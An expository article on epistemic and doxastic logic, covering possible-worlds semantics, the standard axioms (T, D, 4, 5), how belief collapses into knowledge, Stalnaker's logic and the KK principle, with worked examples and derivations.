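# Logics of knowledge, belief and common knowledge, and the idealised agents they describe

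## Knowledge and belief as operators over possible worlds

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge, and doxastic logic is the logic of belief. In these logics, the phrases "agent a knows that" and "agent a believes that" are operators, which form a new sentence when placed in front of a sentence, as "it is not the case that" does. The agent may be a person, a player in a game or a computer processor. Philosophers use the logics to state disputed principles exactly, such as the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Computer scientists use them to reason about what each process in a network can know about the others, and game theorists use them to reason about players who reason about one another.

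The standard logics describe an agent who knows every consequence of what she knows. No such person exists, so a question that comes up throughout the subject is what kind of agent the formulas describe. The answer depends largely on how the operators get their meaning.

### The language

The language starts with atomic sentences, written p, q and so on. Each stands for a fact, such as "there is a hen in the yard", and the logic ignores the English sentence's internal structure. The usual connectives build larger sentences from these: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then". Epistemic logic adds two operators for each agent. If φ is any sentence, K_a φ means "agent a knows that φ" and B_a φ means "agent a believes that φ".

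Since K_a φ is itself a sentence, another operator can go in front of it. K_b K_a p means that b knows that a knows that p, and K_a ¬K_b p means that a knows that b does not know that p. Two common combinations have their own English readings. K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p means that a knows *whether* p, and ¬K_a ¬p, "a does not know that p is false", means that a considers p possible.

### Worlds an agent cannot rule out

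An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) shows how the truth value of K_a p is determined. Zoe can hear the yard but cannot see it. Hens in this yard always cluck, and the dog, if there is one, never barks. The two atomic sentences "there is a hen" (p) and "there is a dog" (q) give four possibilities. Suppose that there is in fact a hen and no dog. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out the two possibilities without a hen. Hearing no barking rules out neither of the others. Both remaining possibilities include a hen, so Zoe knows that there is a hen, but only one includes a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

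An agent knows something exactly when it is true in every world she cannot rule out. A "world" here can be as small as a state of Zoe's yard. Jaakko Hintikka, the Finnish philosopher who introduced this way of interpreting knowledge, came to prefer the word "scenario", though "world" is still in use. He called philosophers' habit of speaking of possible worlds a symptom of "intellectual megalomania", in a remark quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*.

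Possible worlds show how one piece of knowledge relates to others, but they don't define knowledge in simpler terms. An online textbook chapter, also titled *Epistemic Logic*, cites the philosopher David Lewis's account, on which a world is open to someone if he knows nothing, explicitly or implicitly, that rules it out as the one he lives in. This account already relies on the notion of knowledge to explain which worlds are open. Lewis's use of "implicitly" also suggests that the knower may not have everything he knows in mind.

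The formal version goes by the name of a Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke. It has three parts:

- a set of worlds, with at least one member;
- for each agent a, an accessibility relation R_a, which links a world w to a world v when a, at w, cannot rule out v;
- a valuation, which is a list of the atomic sentences true at each world.

Given a model, every sentence of the language has a truth value at every world. For atomic sentences one looks at the list. ¬φ is true at w when φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true at w when both parts are. The clause for knowledge is the only new one:

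K_a φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that w R_a v.

The same rule covers nested sentences. K_b K_a p is true at w exactly when K_a p is true at every world that b leaves open at w, which requires p to be true at every world that a leaves open at each of those worlds.

Belief works in the same way but has its own relation. If R_a links the worlds that a cannot tell apart, then it links every world to itself, since a cannot tell a world from itself, and so whatever a knows is true. The worlds compatible with what a *believes* may not include the actual one. If someone plays Zoe a recording of clucking, she may believe that there is a hen in the yard when there is none. Every world compatible with her beliefs then has a hen in the yard, so B_a p is true although p is false.

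### Three worlds and two agents

Models with more than one agent can represent what agents know about each other's knowledge. Suppose a and b both know that p, but b does not know that a knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry models this with three worlds. The model is easier to read with a story, adapted here from an e-mail example that *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) uses for a related purpose.

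Let p be "dinner is on Sunday". The decision is b's. If dinner is on, b e-mails a, who may or may not have read the message yet. If dinner is off, b sends nothing. The worlds are:

- w1, the actual world: dinner is on, and a has read the message;
- w2: dinner is on, but a has not read the message;
- w3: dinner is off, and there is no message.

Each agent's relation links every world to itself. Beyond that there are only two links. Agent b cannot tell w1 from w2, having no way to see whether a has opened the e-mail. Agent a cannot tell w2 from w3, having read nothing in either. Applying the truth clause gives:

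| Sentence | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | false |
| K_a p | true | false | false |
| K_b p | true | true | false |
| K_a K_b p | true | false | false |
| K_b K_a p | false | false | false |

Take the column for w1. The only world a leaves open there is w1 itself, where p is true, so K_a p is true. Agent b leaves open w1 and w2, and p is true at both, so K_b p is true as well. For K_b K_a p one has to check K_a p at those same two worlds. It is true at w1. At w2 it is false, because from w2 agent a cannot rule out w3, where dinner is off. So b does not know that a knows. (Nor does b know that a *doesn't* know, since at w1 a does.)

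Whoever draws the links also commits herself to all the facts about what the agents know of each other's knowledge, to any depth of nesting, even if she never considered them. For example, a knows at all three worlds that b knows whether dinner is on. At w2, a leaves open only two worlds, one where b knows that dinner is on and one where b knows that it is off.

The worlds w1 and w2 can't be merged, although p is true at both and so their atomic facts are the same. Suppose a model had only one world, u, where p is true, and suppose u is actual. If b knows p, then b leaves open no world other than u. Since a knows p at u, a knows p at every world b leaves open, so by the truth clause b knows that a knows p. Deleting w1 and making w2 the actual world also fails, because a then doesn't know p. The worlds w1 and w2 differ in a's information, which the model represents by the links that lead out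 of each world.

A model with one agent typically needs no more worlds than there are combinations of atomic facts. With several agents, the number of worlds needed has no upper limit. According to the encyclopedia entry, for any fixed finite number of worlds, some sentence about what agents know of each other's knowledge is true in no model of that size but is true in larger ones. In the dinner model, both agents know that dinner is on, but b does not know that both know it. Common knowledge rules this out because it requires that everyone knows, that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

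### Validity, proof and normal logics

Everything so far concerns particular models, but logicians also want to know which sentences stay true for any choice of worlds, links and atomic facts. A sentence is *valid* in a class of models if it is true at every world of every model in the class.

Here is a sentence that is valid in the class of all Kripke models:

K_a(p → q) → (K_a p → K_a q).

If a knows at a world w that p implies q, and also knows that p, then "p → q" and p are both true at every world a leaves open. So q is true at all those worlds too, and a knows q at w. Every sentence of the form K_a(p → q) → (K_a p → K_a q) is therefore true, whatever the accessibility relation. This is the *distribution axiom*, also called K. The principle K_a p → p, that what a knows is true, does depend on the relation. In a model with one world, where p is false and R_a links that world to nothing,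 a leaves no worlds open. Then p is trivially true at every world a leaves open, so K_a p is true while p is false. The principle becomes valid only in the class of models where every world is accessible from itself, and several other candidate axioms correspond to conditions on the relation in the same way.

Truth in all models is an awkward thing to check directly, because there are infinitely many of them. An *axiom system* offers another route, which uses only the shapes of sentences. It consists of some axioms and some rules, and a derivation in it is a finite list in which every line is either an axiom or comes from earlier lines by a rule. The last line of a derivation is a theorem. The basic system of epistemic logic has as axioms the tautologies of propositional logic and the distribution axiom, and it has two rules. Modus ponens leads from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. *Necessitation* leads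 from φ to K_a φ. A short derivation shows all four ingredients at work:

1. (p ∧ q) → p, a tautology.
2. K_a((p ∧ q) → p), by necessitation from line 1.
3. K_a((p ∧ q) → p) → (K_a(p ∧ q) → K_a p), an instance of distribution.
4. K_a(p ∧ q) → K_a p, by modus ponens from lines 2 and 3.

So anyone who knows a conjunction knows its first half, and the derivation never mentioned a world.

Necessitation applies only to theorems, which are sentences derivable with no premises about how things happen to be. It does not allow the step from "p is true" to "a knows that p", which would make every agent know every truth. At w2 in the dinner model, for example, p is true and a does not know it.

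Two results tie derivations to models. A system is *sound* for a class of models if every theorem is valid in the class, and *complete* if every sentence valid in the class is a theorem. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues set out both results for the basic system and the class of all Kripke models. Soundness is the easy half: the axioms are valid, and the rules lead from valid sentences only to valid sentences. (For necessitation, if φ is true at every world of every model, it is certainly true at the worlds a leaves open.)

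To prove completeness, one has to show that any sentence φ with no derivation is false at some world. The proof builds worlds out of sentences. A set of sentences is consistent if no finite part of it is refutable in the system, and maximal if no other sentence can be added without making it inconsistent. For every sentence, a maximal consistent set contains either that sentence or its negation, so it fully describes a world. These sets serve as the worlds, and one is linked to another for agent a when the second contains everything that a knows according to the first. One can then show that a sentence is true at such a world exactly when it belongs to the set. If φ has no derivation, ¬φ is consistent, so some maximal consistent set contains ¬φ, and φ is false there.

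That model is enormous, but any sentence of length n that is true at some world of some model is also true at some world of a model with at most 2^n worlds. A computer can therefore, in principle, decide validity by search.

A *normal modal logic* is any set of sentences that contains the tautologies and all instances of the distribution axiom and is closed under modus ponens and necessitation. The basic system yields the smallest one. Stronger logics of knowledge add axioms to it, and logics of belief have the same core with B_a in place of K_a. The sentences valid in any class of models defined by conditions on accessibility form a normal logic. Anyone who accepts Kripke models of knowledge must therefore accept distribution and necessitation, though nearly everything else is open to dispute. Together, these two principles imply that the agent knows every theorem and everything that follows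 from what she knows. This idealisation is called logical omniscience, and no change to the accessibility relation removes it.

### Where the logics came from, and whom they describe

Medieval logicians had worked on such questions (Ralph Strode published a general system of epistemic rules in 1387), but the modern subject dates from the middle of the twentieth century. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright is usually credited with founding it through work he published in 1951. *Deontic Logic*, one of his papers from that year, concerned obligation, and its revised text (von Wright 1956) lists the "epistemic modes" alongside necessity and permission. In these modes, a proposition may be verified (known to be true), falsified (known to be false) or undecided. Von Wright remarked that logicians had not yet treated them much. He also rejected necessitation for knowledge, denying that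 tautologies are automatically verified, since "a proposition may be tautologous (contradictory) without our knowing it".

Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) supplied the possible-worlds interpretation of knowledge and belief. His basic assumption, as he put it in 1969, was that ascribing any such attitude to someone means dividing the possible worlds into those that accord with it and those that don't (quoted in Rendsvig and Symons, *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, 2019). The 1962 book used partial descriptions of worlds. Kripke's models came into general use during the 1960s and became the standard.

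Economists and computer scientists then took up the subject. Robert Aumann's 1976 paper on agreement brought an equivalent framework into economics. It partitions the possible states into groups, and a person cannot tell apart the states within a group. Robert Moore applied formal treatments of knowledge to artificial intelligence in 1977. Daniel Lehmann, and Joseph Halpern with Yoram Moses, gave the first treatments of common knowledge in epistemic logic in 1984. A regular conference on reasoning about knowledge began in 1986, and two textbooks by computer scientists followed in 1995.

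The newcomers' agents were often not people. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe two processors and three variables, x, y and z, each of which is 0 or 1. Processor a can read x and y, and processor b can read y and z. Processor a cannot distinguish two states when x and y have the same values in both. So a knows the value of y but not of z, and it knows that b knows the value of y. "Knows" here means only that the processor's inputs determine the fact, whether or not the processor draws any inferences. In that sense, it is not a serious problem that the processor "knows" every theorem of logic.

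K_a is harder to interpret when the agents are people, and the textbook chapter offers two readings. K_a may stand for the knowledge of an idealised agent with unlimited logical powers, or for the implicit knowledge of an ordinary agent, which is everything that follows from what she knows, whether or not she has noticed it. The second reading makes the formulas true of real people, but the formulas then describe what people's information contains rather than what they know. An idealised agent can be treated as a norm, so that the logic specifies how people ought to reason. Yap, in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, instead takes the logic as descriptive and compares its models with the idealised models of the sciences.

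Besides treating agents as omniscient, the model idealises them by giving them all the same list of atomic sentences, fixed before anyone starts to reason. It can represent Zoe as not knowing whether there is a dog in the yard, but it cannot represent her as never having considered the possibility.

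## Axioms for knowledge and axioms for belief

Every normal logic of knowledge includes the distribution axiom and necessitation, but an agent who obeys both may still "know" falsehoods or contradictions, and may not know what she knows. Logicians rule out these possibilities with further axioms. The four most important each correspond to a condition on the accessibility relation R_a.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on R_a |
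|---|---|---|---|
| T (truth) | K_a φ → φ | Whatever a knows is true. | Reflexive: every world has a link to itself. |
| D (consistency) | K_a φ → ¬K_a ¬φ | If a knows φ, she does not also know its negation. | Serial: every world has a link to at least one world. |
| 4 (positive introspection) | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | If a knows φ, she knows that she knows it. | Transitive: if w R_a v and v R_a u, then w R_a u. |
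| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | If a does not know φ, she knows that she does not. | Euclidean: if w R_a u and w R_a v, then u R_a v. |

Each axiom has a twin for belief, with B_a in place of K_a.

Almost everyone accepts T for knowledge and rejects it for belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka treated this as the defining difference between the two notions. T also implies that you can never know certain truths about your own ignorance. In the online textbook chapter's example, someone tells you, "A thief has your phone, and you don't know it." This may well be true, but you can never know it. If you knew "p, and I do not know p", you would know p, and you would also know that you do not know p. By T, it would follow that you do not know p, which is a contradiction.

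D matters mainly for belief. In a Kripke model, an agent believes a contradiction only at a world with no outgoing links, where she trivially believes everything. For knowledge, D follows from T, since a world with a link to itself has at least one outgoing link.

Axioms 4 and 5 concern an agent's access to her own mind. Zoe, who heard clucking and no barking, satisfies both. In both of the worlds she considers possible, she knows that there is a hen, so she knows that she knows it. She doesn't know in either world that there is a dog, so she knows that she doesn't know it.

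### Proving a correspondence

The correspondences concern a *frame*, which is a Kripke model without its list of atomic facts. Every instance of an axiom is true at every world of a frame, whatever atomic facts one adds, exactly when the relation meets the condition in the table. The atomic facts must be allowed to vary because some choices of them make an instance true even when the relation fails the condition. For example, K_a p → p is true at any world where p is true, even if that world has no link to itself.

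The Euclidean condition is the least familiar of the four, so here is a proof that it makes axiom 5 valid. Suppose that R_a is Euclidean and that ¬K_a φ is true at w. Then at w, a leaves open some world v where φ is false. Let u be any world she leaves open at w. Since w R_a u and w R_a v, the condition gives u R_a v. So she also leaves v open at u, and ¬K_a φ is true at u. Since u was arbitrary, K_a ¬K_a φ is true at w.

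For the other direction, suppose the condition fails, so there are worlds w, u and v with w R_a u and w R_a v but not u R_a v. Let p be false at v and true everywhere else. At w the agent does not know p, because she considers v possible. At u she does know p, because she rules out v, the only world where p is false. Since she considers u possible at w, she does not know at w that she doesn't know p, so axiom 5 is false at w.

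### S4, S5 and KD45

Adding these axioms to the basic system gives the standard logics:

- S4 has T and 4. Its frames are reflexive and transitive.
- S5 has T and 5. Its frames are reflexive and Euclidean.
- KD45 has D, 4 and 5, usually for belief. Its frames are serial, transitive and Euclidean. (The K in the name is the distribution axiom.)

Many authors list 4 among the axioms of S5 as well, for the sake of clarity, but it adds nothing, because T and 5 already imply it:

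1. K_a ¬K_a φ → ¬K_a φ, an instance of T.
2. K_a φ → ¬K_a ¬K_a φ, by contraposition from line 1.
3. ¬K_a ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a ¬K_a φ, an instance of 5, with ¬K_a φ in place of φ.
4. K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a ¬K_a φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ¬K_a ¬K_a φ → K_a φ, by contraposition from axiom 5.
6. K_a(¬K_a ¬K_a φ → K_a φ), by necessitation from line 5.
7. K_a ¬K_a ¬K_a φ → K_a K_a φ, by distribution and modus ponens from line 6.
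8. K_a φ → K_a K_a φ, from lines 4 and 7.

So anyone who doubts positive introspection, as a number of philosophers do, has to give up negative introspection too, or else T.

The same result follows more quickly from the frames. Suppose R_a is reflexive and Euclidean, and w R_a v. Since w R_a w, the Euclidean condition gives v R_a w, so R_a is symmetric. If also v R_a u, then v R_a w and v R_a u together give w R_a u, so R_a is transitive. R_a is therefore an equivalence relation, and it divides the worlds as Aumann's partition does.

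Reading accessibility as "cannot tell apart" therefore commits one to S5. Axiom 5 causes no problem for the processor that can read x and y but not z. In every state with the same x and y, the processor does not know the value of z, so it "knows" that it does not know it.

KD45 describes an agent who may be wrong about the world but never about her own beliefs. Herzig (2017), in *Epistemic logics*, gives the example of two children with muddy foreheads, the first of whom wrongly believes that hers is clean. Her belief relation leads from the actual world, where both are muddy, to a single world where only the other child is muddy, and from that world only to itself. In every KD45 frame, the relation leads from each world to a group of one or more worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs, and from each member of that group to exactly the same group.

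Every world in the group therefore has a link to itself, so all her beliefs are true at that world. This means that a KD45 agent believes, of each of her beliefs, that it is true. Herzig notes that, for a single agent of this kind, one can rewrite any formula as an equivalent one in which no belief operator stands inside another.

### The agent who wrongly thinks she knows

Suppose the recording of clucking has fooled Zoe, and she is sure she knows there is a hen in the yard. By T, she does not know that there is a hen. By 5, she knows that she does not know it. People believe what they know, so she believes that she does not know it. But she also believes that she does know it, so her beliefs are contradictory even though she has reasoned perfectly well.

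Stalnaker (2006) gives this argument against the axiom in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*. The textbook chapter makes the same point with the contrapositive of axiom 5, ¬K_a ¬K_a p → K_a p, which means that if you don't know that you don't know p, then you know p. Only people who never mistake a false belief for knowledge satisfy this.

Idealising agents as perfect reasoners is not enough to justify 5, because Zoe's mistake does not come from poor reasoning, and a good enough recording would fool a perfect logician too. Game theorists and computer scientists often assume agents who reason perfectly about their own information, and it is natural to assume that such agents also have a complete view of that information. But keeping 5 requires assuming either that agents are never fooled or that they never take themselves to know something when they are fooled about it.

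Hintikka had rejected axiom 5 in 1962 on different grounds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reconstructs. On his account, someone who claims to know something commits herself to keeping that claim whatever she learns later. The alternatives to an agent's situation are therefore the situations in which she knows at least as much as she does now. Hintikka accepted axiom 4 because her knowledge carries over to all these alternatives.

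Her ignorance does not carry over. Let s1 be a situation in which Zoe does not know that there is a dog in the yard, and s2 one in which a neighbour has told her that there is. s2 is an alternative to s1 because she knows more there, but s1 is not an alternative to s2 because she knows less there. S5 requires that whenever one situation is an alternative to another, the second is also an alternative to the first. At s1 Zoe leaves open s2, where she does know that there is a dog, so she does not know that she doesn't know, and axiom 5 fails.

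The strength of this argument depends on what accessibility means. If the accessible worlds are those that Zoe cannot tell from the actual one now, s2 is not accessible, since she can tell that no neighbour has spoken to her. On this reading, a defender of S5 can keep the axiom while granting that ignorance is less durable than knowledge. The argument from the recording is harder to answer, because it does not depend on a special account of what knowledge commits one to. Nearly all epistemologists now reject negative introspection, including most of those who accept positive introspection.

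### How belief collapses into knowledge

Most of the trouble appears once a logic contains both operators and has to relate them. Two linking principles look reasonable:

- K_a φ → B_a φ: knowledge implies belief. Hintikka accepted this, and noted that Plato is committed to it in the *Theaetetus*.
- B_a φ → B_a K_a φ: whoever believes something believes that she knows it. This principle, often called strong belief, comes from the philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen (1978). It suits conviction better than mere opinion.

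Add them to S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, and the following derivation goes through:

1. ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ, axiom 5 for knowledge.
2. K_a ¬K_a φ → B_a ¬K_a φ, since knowledge implies belief.
3. B_a ¬K_a φ → ¬B_a K_a φ, by D for belief.
4. B_a K_a φ → K_a φ, by contraposition from lines 1 to 3.
5. B_a φ → B_a K_a φ, strong belief.
6. B_a φ → K_a φ, from lines 4 and 5.

Line 4 is the argument about Zoe in symbols: nobody can wrongly believe that they know something. The logician Frans Voorbraak drew attention to it in 1993. Line 6 is worse, because there belief implies knowledge. Knowledge also implies belief, so the two operators are equivalent, and by T every belief is true. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann had stated this result in 1986.

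The proof uses only four assumptions: axiom 5 for knowledge, D for belief and the two linking principles. Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that no three of them are enough, so giving up any one prevents the collapse.

Dropping D has little appeal. In a normal logic, an agent with inconsistent beliefs believes everything.

In 1996, Joseph Halpern proposed weakening the principle that knowledge implies belief, so that it covers only sentences without knowledge or belief operators. Line 2 then fails, because ¬K_a φ contains a knowledge operator. This works as logic, but Zoe would then know that she does not know there is a hen, yet not believe that she does not know this. It is hard to see what state of mind that would be.

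### Giving up strong belief

A more popular choice is to keep S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, and drop strong belief. Halpern, Samet and Segev study such a logic in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief* (2009). Its agents also know what they believe (B_a φ → K_a B_a φ).

A model with two worlds, h and r, shows how this works. At h, a real hen is clucking, and at r there is only a recording. Zoe cannot tell h from r, so her knowledge relation links each world to both. Her belief relation links each world only to h. At r she therefore wrongly believes that there is a hen, so false belief is possible. But she is a modest agent. She does not believe that she *knows* there is a hen, and is certain that she doesn't, because even at h she cannot rule out r.

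Lines 1 to 4 of the collapse still hold, so Zoe has to be modest. Another drawback is that at h she hears a real hen and still does not know that there is one. Links in S5 run both ways, so if someone who is being fooled leaves open the case in which all is well, in that case she must also leave open that she is being fooled. An S5 agent can therefore lose knowledge merely because an undetectable error was possible.

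Halpern and colleagues proved that, in this logic, an agent's belief relation determines her knowledge relation. Her knowledge relation links two worlds exactly when some world is compatible with her beliefs at both. But they also proved that no formula containing only the belief operator is equivalent to K_a p.

Strong belief is also unsuitable if "believes" means only "thinks more likely than not". One can think a train will probably be late without thinking that one knows it. But as Herzig points out, someone who believes φ and believes ψ in this sense may not believe "φ and ψ". Before the roll of a fair die, "at most four" and "at least three" each have probability two thirds, but their conjunction has probability one third. Such a belief operator is not normal, and ordinary Kripke models cannot represent it.

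### Stalnaker's logic

The remaining option is to reject axiom 5 for knowledge, which Herzig, following Lenzen, calls the culprit. Stalnaker took this route and kept strong belief, since the belief in question was "subjective certainty". Knowledge in this logic obeys S4. Belief obeys D, along with the two linking principles from the collapse and two principles of access to one's own beliefs:

- B_a φ → K_a B_a φ: an agent knows what she believes.
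- ¬B_a φ → K_a ¬B_a φ: she knows what she does not believe.

The second resembles axiom 5 but is easier to defend. Whether Zoe *knows* that there is a hen depends partly on what is in the yard, so a recording of clucking can mislead her about whether she knows it. The recording does not mislead her about whether she *believes* it, because that depends only on her.

From these axioms Stalnaker derived an equivalence that makes the belief operator redundant:

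B_a φ ↔ ¬K_a ¬K_a φ.

An agent believes φ exactly when, for all she knows, she knows φ. Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018) give a short proof in *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*. Suppose she believes φ. By strong belief, she believes that she knows φ. By D, she does not believe that she doesn't know φ. Knowledge implies belief, so she does not know that she doesn't know φ. In other words, for all she knows, she knows φ. Conversely, suppose that for all she knows, she knows φ. Then, because knowledge implies belief, for all she knows, she believes φ. But if she did not believe φ, she would know that she did not. So she believes φ.

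With this equivalence, one can translate D for belief into a principle about knowledge:

¬K_a ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a ¬φ.

Axiom .2 says that if, for all an agent knows, she knows φ, then she knows that she does not know ¬φ. Adding it to S4 gives S4.2. The matching condition on models is *confluence*: if agent a leaves open both u and v at some world, then there is a world she leaves open at both u and v. S4 alone does not imply .2, so Stalnaker's axioms about belief strengthen the logic of knowledge. In the combined system, the theorems that mention only knowledge are exactly those of S4.2, which *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) formalises for a computer proof checker. Klein and colleagues prove that the theorems that mention only belief are exactly those of KD45. One can also start from S4.2, define believing φ as not knowing that one does not know φ, and recover all of Stalnaker's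 axioms.

Removing the knowledge link from h to r, while keeping both worlds, now gives the right result for Zoe's case. Accessibility now means that a world is compatible with what she knows. It can no longer mean that she cannot tell two worlds apart, since that relation is symmetric. At h she hears a real hen and knows that there is one. At r she does not know this, but h is compatible with what she knows, so for all she knows, she does know it. By the equivalence, she therefore believes at r that there is a hen, and for the same reason she believes that she knows it. Both of these beliefs are false, but her beliefs are consistent, and axiom 5 is false at r.

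A third world, g, shows that knowledge in this logic can be more than true belief. At g there is a hen in the yard, but Zoe hears only the recording, which drowns it out. She leaves all three worlds open there. She believes that there is a hen, because h is open, and she is right. But r is open too, so she does not know it. Klein and colleagues use a three-world model of this shape to prove that knowledge and true belief can differ. The story resembles Edmund Gettier's 1963 examples of people whose justified beliefs are true only by luck.

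The axioms permit this difference but do not require it. Halpern and colleagues show that if belief satisfies KD45 and knowledge is defined as true belief, the logic of knowledge is S4.4, which is S4 plus negative introspection for truths only: φ → (¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ). Franz von Kutschera had proposed S4.4 as the logic of knowledge in 1976. All theorems of S4 and S4.2 are also theorems of S4.4, so they hold even if knowledge is only true belief. Halpern and colleagues count this against all three logics. They instead define an S5 knowledge operator as a KD45 belief operator for which the agent's beliefs cannot be false, which leaves no room for luck. Their objection is strong if the axioms are supposed to settle what knowledge is, but weaker if the axioms only set out what follows from knowing something and leave the rest to epistemology.

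*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2016) raises a different difficulty, that Stalnaker's principles are plausible only if "knows" changes meaning between them. In one sense, you know what the evidence you have establishes. For example, if you measure your height and the result rules out six feet or more, you know that you are under six feet. In a weaker sense, you know whatever you could come to know from available evidence. Strong belief is doubtful in the first sense, because you can be certain of something, notice that your evidence doesn't establish it, and so not be certain that you know it. You may still be certain that someone could find evidence that does. To resolve this, the paper adds a third operator, for what is knowable, and defines belief in terms of both knowledge and knowability.

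Stalnaker's definition of belief also depends on positive introspection, which he accepted only "provisionally". Klein and colleagues removed this axiom, 4, from the logic of knowledge. Belief still obeys KD45 if Stalnaker's other axioms are kept. But if one keeps only T and .2 and defines belief as ¬K_a ¬K_a φ, belief is no longer normal. Their counterexample has four worlds. At the first, the agent leaves open a second world where she knows p and a third where she knows q, so by the definition she believes p and believes q. She knows both only at the fourth world, which she leaves open at the second and third worlds but not at the first, so she does not believe "p and q". If accessibility were transitive, as axiom 4 requires, she would also leave the fourth world open at the first and so would believe the conjunction.

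## Knowing that one knows

Stalnaker accepted positive introspection, axiom 4, only provisionally. Together with T, the axiom makes repeated knowledge redundant for a single agent:

1. K_a K_a p → K_a p, an instance of T.
2. K_a p → K_a K_a p, an instance of axiom 4.
3. K_a p ↔ K_a K_a p, from lines 1 and 2.

Substituting K_a p for p in line 3 gives K_a K_a p ↔ K_a K_a K_a p, and so on for any number of operators. If Zoe knows that there is a hen in the yard, she also knows that she knows it, and likewise at every further level, but none of this adds to her original knowledge. Without axiom 4, each added operator can make the claim stronger. *Knowing that you do not know everything* (2026) models introspection more generally, as repeated application of a knowledge operator, with positive introspection as an optional assumption.

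This collapse does not happen with two agents, because axiom 4 removes an operator only when it is next to another for the same agent. K_b K_b K_a p therefore shrinks to K_b K_a p and no further. In the dinner model, both agents satisfy axiom 4 and both know at w1 that dinner is on, but b does not know that a knows.

Axiom 4, taken literally, is too strong for people. A small child may know that it is raining without having the concept of knowledge. Philosophers therefore usually debate a weaker "KK principle", that anyone who knows p is *in a position* to know that she knows it. Even this needs exceptions. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, mention someone who knows a friend's phone number but can recall it only by dialling without thinking. He seems to be in no position to know that he knows it. The interesting question is whether the principle fails for someone who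 has the concepts, can use what she knows in reasoning and reasons perfectly.

### Hintikka's conclusive evidence

Hintikka returned to the principle in 1970, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument. Evidence for p is conclusive if, once you have it, no further inquiry could give you a reason to stop believing p. The argument assumes that knowing p requires conclusive evidence. Suppose your evidence leaves open that you don't know p. Then further inquiry could, in principle, reveal that you don't know it. That would be a reason to stop believing p, since you shouldn't believe what you don't know, so your evidence was not conclusive. Conclusive evidence for p must therefore rule out that you don't know p, which puts you in a position to know that you do.

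The argument depends on a very demanding reading of "know". Zoe's evidence for the hen is not conclusive, because she would have reason to doubt it if a neighbour told her, even falsely, that someone had been playing recordings of clucking. Hintikka accepted that everyday knowledge may be different. He thought many philosophers had used this strong concept, but he didn't recommend it, partly because evidence that makes further inquiry pointless puts an end to discussion.

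Some formal models assume the durability that Hintikka's reading requires. In the logic of *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025), an agent's information carries over to every state she considers possible. This makes accessibility transitive, so positive introspection is valid, but negative introspection fails, as it did for Hintikka.

Whether the KK principle holds for the everyday concept of knowledge depends largely on what turns a true belief into knowledge. If a belief counts as knowledge because a reliable process produced it, you may know something while having no idea how reliable the process was. Many philosophers who hold such views reject the principle, though some have tried to keep it, as the replies below show.

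### The distant tree

Timothy Williamson's argument against the principle, published in 1992 and developed in a book of 2000, concerns a man called Mr Magoo who judges the height of a distant tree by eye. Suppose that the tree is 100 inches tall, and count heights in whole inches. Magoo can see that the tree is not 0 inches tall, but his eyesight is not good enough to tell apart two heights that differ by an inch. The argument makes five assumptions:

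- Starting point: Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
- Margin for error: for each number n, Magoo knows that if he knows n inches to be the wrong height, then n + 1 inches is wrong too.
- KK: if Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it.
- Closure: Magoo knows whatever follows from what he knows.
- Truth: whatever Magoo knows is true.

The margin assumption rests on the limits of Magoo's eyesight. If the tree were n + 1 inches tall, he could not tell it by eye from a tree of n inches, so he would not know that it isn't n inches tall. Therefore, if he does know that it isn't n inches tall, it isn't n + 1 inches tall either. Magoo can work this out from what he knows about his eyesight, so he knows it too.

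The argument starts from Magoo's knowledge that the tree is not 0 inches tall. By KK, he knows that he knows this. He also knows that if he knows this, the tree is not 1 inch tall. By closure, in the form of the distribution axiom, he therefore knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall. Repeating these steps takes him to 2 inches, and after 100 rounds he knows that the tree is not 100 inches tall. By the truth assumption, it is not 100 inches tall, which contradicts the fact that it is.

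At least one assumption must be false. Some philosophers deny closure, but it holds in every normal logic, and giving up the starting point would mean that Magoo learns nothing by looking. This leaves the margin assumption and KK, and Williamson rejects KK.

Most of Williamson's critics attack the margin assumption, a pattern that Srinivasan (2013) notes in *Are We Luminous?* for a closely related argument. Williamson supports the assumption with a *safety* condition, on which a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, points out that safety does not support the assumption if the quantity could not easily have been different. Perhaps an old tree in a park could not easily have been an inch shorter. If so, Magoo's belief about its height could not easily have been false, however bad his eyesight. The objection does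 not apply to Das and Salow's version of the story, where Magoo is in a contest to judge randomly selected trees and could easily have faced a shorter one.

Others reject safety itself. In an example by Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, the person next to you has just won the lottery and would have poisoned your water if she had lost. You seem to know that your water is pure, although your belief could easily have been false. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the key premise of Williamson's related argument about feeling cold is plausible without safety. The premise about Magoo is too, because if he can't tell 99 inches from 100, it is hard to see how he could know by looking at a 100-inch tree that it isn't 99 inches tall.

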